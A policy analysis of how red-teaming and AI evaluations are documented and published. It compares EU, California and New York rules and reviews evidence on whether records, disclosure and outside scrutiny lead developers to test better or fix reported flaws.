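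NIST kept the plan general because testing methods are changing too fast for detailed rules. The standard would mostly define terms and help organisations choose suitable methods. NIST notes that AI developers use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with one another and with other fields, and wants to avoid this. NIST defines testing as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, which would exclude an improvised exercise like the one at DEF CON. Such an exercise could still count as an evaluation, a broader category that also requires a clear and documented method. Agreed terms would make records easier to compare, but the standard would not list what a red team should record.

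### Keeping records and publishing them

When a company has to publish its conclusions, investigators can later check them against any records the law also made it keep. The EU relies mostly on records that the public can't see, while the two states rely mostly on published summaries with few records behind them. Many of the largest developers will have to comply with both kinds of law. The AI Office could then compare a company's public summary in California with its confidential file in Brussels, but nobody outside government has a legal right to make that comparison.

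| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | RAISE Act, 2025 text (replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No longer relevant |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models |
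| Must keep | Descriptions of evaluations, their results, and measures for adversarial testing | Information redacted from published documents | As in California | Tests and results in enough detail for others to rerun the procedure; the full safety protocol |
| Must publish | Nothing about adversarial testing under Article 55 or Annex XI | Framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | As in California | Safety protocol, with redactions |
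| What officials can see | The documentation and, on request, the model | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | The protocol, with few redactions |
| How long records are kept | Annex XI sets no period | Five years | Five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |

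## Does documentation change what developers do?

Lawmakers who require records and summaries presumably expect them to make AI safer. Keeping records could make a team test better, publishing them could let outsiders find errors, and exposure could push developers to fix problems. One can happen without the others. A team might keep excellent records that no outsider reads, or outsiders might find a serious flaw that the developer ignores. Little of the research is about red-teaming, so the evidence comes mainly from work on documenting datasets, models and software sold to governments.

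### Do teams that write things down test better?

A tester who has to give a reason for each attack may notice that the attacks are all alike while there is still time to try something else. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) looked for evidence of this kind of effect across 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies. Their review for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, is titled *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*. It found mixed support for the idea that documentation makes people think harder about harm. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical evidence. Most of the proposers had tested their method by filling it in themselves, which is weak evidence of how a busy engineer would use it.

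One study in the review gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset, and gave some of them the dataset's documentation too. Those who had it were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted. The others often recognised the problems once the researcher pressed them, and both groups had trouble planning what to do about them. The study was small and tested the effect of reading documentation rather than writing it. It suggests that a good red-teaming record could help a developer's staff see a problem sooner without helping them solve it.

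Writing documentation can start useful discussions, and one study found that it helped teams identify trade-offs between competing goals. But at a company observed in another study, staff who labelled data understood that identity is complicated, and the company still sorted race into fixed, mutually exclusive categories because business demands came first. A red-teamer's notes may similarly show that an exercise is too narrow, but a manager usually sets the deadline, which may not leave time to broaden it.

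IBM's FactSheets are the source of ABOUT ML's only question about attacks. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020), the company describes how it produced them for nearly two dozen models. A small team interviews the people who will read the document, then the people who know the facts. The team drafts a template and tries filling it in. The people who built and tested the model then complete the template, and the readers go through the result item by item, listing what is missing, confusing or unnecessary. Finally, the team adapts the template for other audiences.

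The interviews matter because model developers find it hard to imagine what readers need, and readers may not know either until asked. Richards and colleagues warn that a company that skips these steps will end up with poor documents, repeated requests for missing information and insufficient testing. That is plausible, but they don't compare the testing of models with and without FactSheets. ABOUT ML's first pilot had the same gap, since its questions covered participants' documents but not whether anyone had tested a system better.

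### The cost in staff time

According to Winecoff and Bogen, practitioners needed two to three hours to complete one extensive dataset form, not counting the time they spent finding the answers. At that rate, a company with 500 datasets would need 1,000 to 1,500 hours. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey about the EU AI Act, found that 47 per cent of respondents spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking their regulatory obligations. Those who gave estimates expected that time to rise considerably, some by half. Those hours cover all such legal work, so the share spent on documentation is unknown.

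A red team's notes can take little extra time because the team is already producing transcripts. If the three people who tested the shop's assistant spent a minute writing a note on each of their 120 conversations, they would add two hours to about 48 hours of work. Measuring takes longer. Labelling 1,800 failed attacks to find out how often a judge raises false alarms would take 30 hours at a minute each.

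Developers who are short of time cut corners on documentation. The studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed describe practitioners who left questions blank or copied text from earlier projects, even when it concerned a different system. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Than, 2022) summarises interviews that Amy Heger and colleagues held with 14 practitioners at a large technology company. The practitioners wanted to write the minimum that served their own short-term purposes. They also resisted questions about how someone might misuse their data, saying that this depended on other people's intentions. A red team can't give that answer, because its threat model includes the attacker's intentions.

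Even teams that test regularly may not be able to produce a complete record. In the interviews for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), practitioners could show an imagined auditor some accuracy checks or bias tests, but most couldn't connect these into an account from data collection to deployment, and one could show only "what we tested last month".

### Form-filling and the fear of candour

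Companies have begun to reward documentation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that many studies from 2018 to 2022 found documentation was often missing, but that in several recent studies, some practitioners' performance targets included good documentation of continuing model evaluation. The targets kept people working on documentation, but they could also encourage people to treat it as a compliance exercise, which practitioners in the same review worried would happen. People interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that existing processes focused more on maintaining documents than on their quality.

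In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), developers called the value of technical documentation beyond legal compliance "negligible". They also thought that formal risk management served auditors rather than their own work. Serving auditors may be a good enough reason to document, but people who see no use for a form may fill it in carelessly, leaving auditors with records that are complete but unreliable.

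Some omissions from documentation are deliberate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may later be used against them in court. The paper cites Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company, the case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. A red team's job is to write down dangers, so a company that follows this advice may keep its red team's findings vague or discuss the worst ones only in meetings.

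The paper's remedy is to require the records and let outsiders scrutinise them. A company would look negligent if it recorded a danger and did nothing, and would break the rules if it recorded nothing, so its safest course would be to look for dangers and deal with them. This is an argument about incentives, not a measured effect, and it depends on which records the law requires companies to keep. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't require developers to keep red-teaming transcripts, so a cautious lawyer could still advise deleting them.

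### Can software write the record?

Automation should make documentation less work, and Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners expected it to save time and keep documents up to date. Software can extract facts such as a model's settings or the size of a dataset, but somebody still has to explain why the team made its choices. Some experts prefer manual documentation for everything, because filling in a form by hand gives people a reason to think.

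*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested a language model that wrote model cards from a project's files and papers. Fifty-four per cent of the cards were entirely correct, and most of the rest had only a few minor inaccuracies. The errors came mainly from speculation and statements that didn't match their cited sources. The cards' quality depended heavily on whether the tool had the accompanying paper.

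Cards written by people don't set a high standard, since fewer than 30 per cent of publicly available ones contain any evaluation results. *MetaGAI* (2026), which introduces a larger test for tools that generate cards, cites earlier work in which automatic generation made documentation more complete. So AI-written cards may well fill in more fields but add errors of their own, a trade-off that someone choosing among hundreds of models might accept.

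In a red-teaming record, an invented answer is worse than a blank because a reviewer would have no reason to doubt it. If a team never wrote down its stopping rule, for example, a language model might supply a plausible one. Logging software such as garak or Inspect avoids this problem by saving the prompts, outputs and scores from the test itself. But neither paper examined attack logs, so they don't show how many hours logging would save a red team. A team that relies on logging should still check the software occasionally, because an error in an automated process will recur with every update.

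### Do outsiders find errors in what companies publish?

The evidence that publication helps outsiders find errors consists mostly of individual cases. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that some high attack success rates came from fairly innocent requests, which they could do because they could read the requests. Reed and colleagues added the human experts' scores that were missing from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both cases outsiders improved on a safety result, but neither case shows that whoever published the result then corrected it.

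Outsiders can do this only if companies publish enough detail. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports developers released with new models and 183 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.62.

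The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers searched for outside papers that evaluated each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, while a developer got a zero for every subject its report didn't mention. They also scored the amount of detail in a report, not the quality of the evaluation. But the developers' average is low even without the comparison, and some of the missing information, such as where training data came from, is available only from them. Similarly, an outsider can attack the released model but can't find out how many attempts the developer's red team made.

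Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people, five of them at for-profit companies. One of the five said companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. Offensive and other sensitive content received the most attention, which an academic said was because companies understand how it can harm their reputation. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their explanations fit the pattern in the reports.

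Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the middle of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that it was feasible. The paper also describes a decline in reporting on bias, but that is less clear. The average score for reporting on bias was 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 for those released in the third. The average can evidently change a lot depending on which models are released in a given quarter.

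*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal to the developers. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of these evaluators. Readers therefore can't count on independent testing to reveal errors in the internal tests.

### Do developers fix what outsiders find?

Publishing a flaw could embarrass a developer, worry its customers or draw a regulator's attention, and any of these might speed up a fix. The most direct evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026 at Harvard University's Belfer Center. They collected evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, then looked for public evidence that companies had acted on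 the findings.

| Stage of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a response that counted | 25 |

The standard for what might be a hazard came from the developers' own published safety frameworks, so companies can't easily object that outsiders made it up. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or restricted access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86 per cent) received no such response. Governments did little more, with some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding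 action in only one case.

Companies did not necessarily ignore the 86 per cent of findings counted as having no response. A company that repaired a flaw quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. It may have had a good reason for silence, such as not wanting to help attackers. For instance, researchers attributed an improvement in Gemini 2.5 Pro partly to their own research on persuasion, but under the Belfer Center's definition it would count only if Google itself had documented the improvement and linked it to that research. Companies also had at most about three months to respond to the latest findings before the study appeared.

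The 25 responses also don't prove that exposure works. A company may have been planning the change already, and a documented safeguard may not stop the attack. All the findings came from published reports, so the study can't show whether companies respond better to public criticism than to a private warning. Private warnings do sometimes work. After researchers reported a flaw that exposed training data, OpenAI fixed it. Public scoring has no obvious record of success, since the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 2024 to 2025, though partly because the index had changed.

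The study provides strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has fixed a reported problem, but much weaker evidence about how often companies fix them. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing flaws and verifying the repairs. If companies had to answer each serious finding by a set date, even with "we disagree" or "fixed, details withheld", the public could at least tell a refusal from a quiet repair.

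### Can documents reassure without informing?

Sceptics have good evidence from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. It asks companies that sell AI to its members to complete a FactSheet with 23 open questions, partly modelled on IBM's. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. The companies usually described clearly what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure without giving a number.

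In another form, a company reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Several companies answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as cutting report-writing time by 70 to 90 per cent. In interviews, sellers often described the form as a way to stand out from competitors. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry and mainly reviews them for completeness.

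An official could therefore read a fully completed form and feel reassured without learning how well the product works. The study shows what the forms lacked, but it didn't measure how many officials were misled. Practitioners in the research that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed also worried about giving readers a false sense of security. More detail doesn't always help either. In one study, a significant proportion of non-technical readers couldn't identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. Even specialists can get too favourable an impression from a selective document, as METR's reviewers found when they compared the public version of Anthropic's risk report with the internal one.

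Defenders of documentation can reply that outsiders can't find errors in a test that left no record. Without transcripts and a customer database, the shop's team would still be reporting 18 leaks instead of 14. Outsiders could run their own attacks on the assistant, but the results would show only how it behaves now, not whether the team counted correctly.

This argument strongly supports keeping transcripts but gives little support to documents like the weaker FactSheets. Readers can't find mistakes in a claim of "90% response accuracy" when the company hasn't described the questions or how it graded the answers. A red-teaming report that says only that experts found no serious problems is just as hard to refute.

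Kuehnert and colleagues see a more modest use for the forms, which is to start a conversation. If a company writes that people review its product for bias, an official can ask who they are and what they check. One official recalled a company that gave honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them as a "gotcha". This use depends on the reader being in a position to ask. A city can refuse to buy until it gets an answer, and an auditor can ask for the transcripts, but a member of the public reading a model report usually has only what the developer chose to include.
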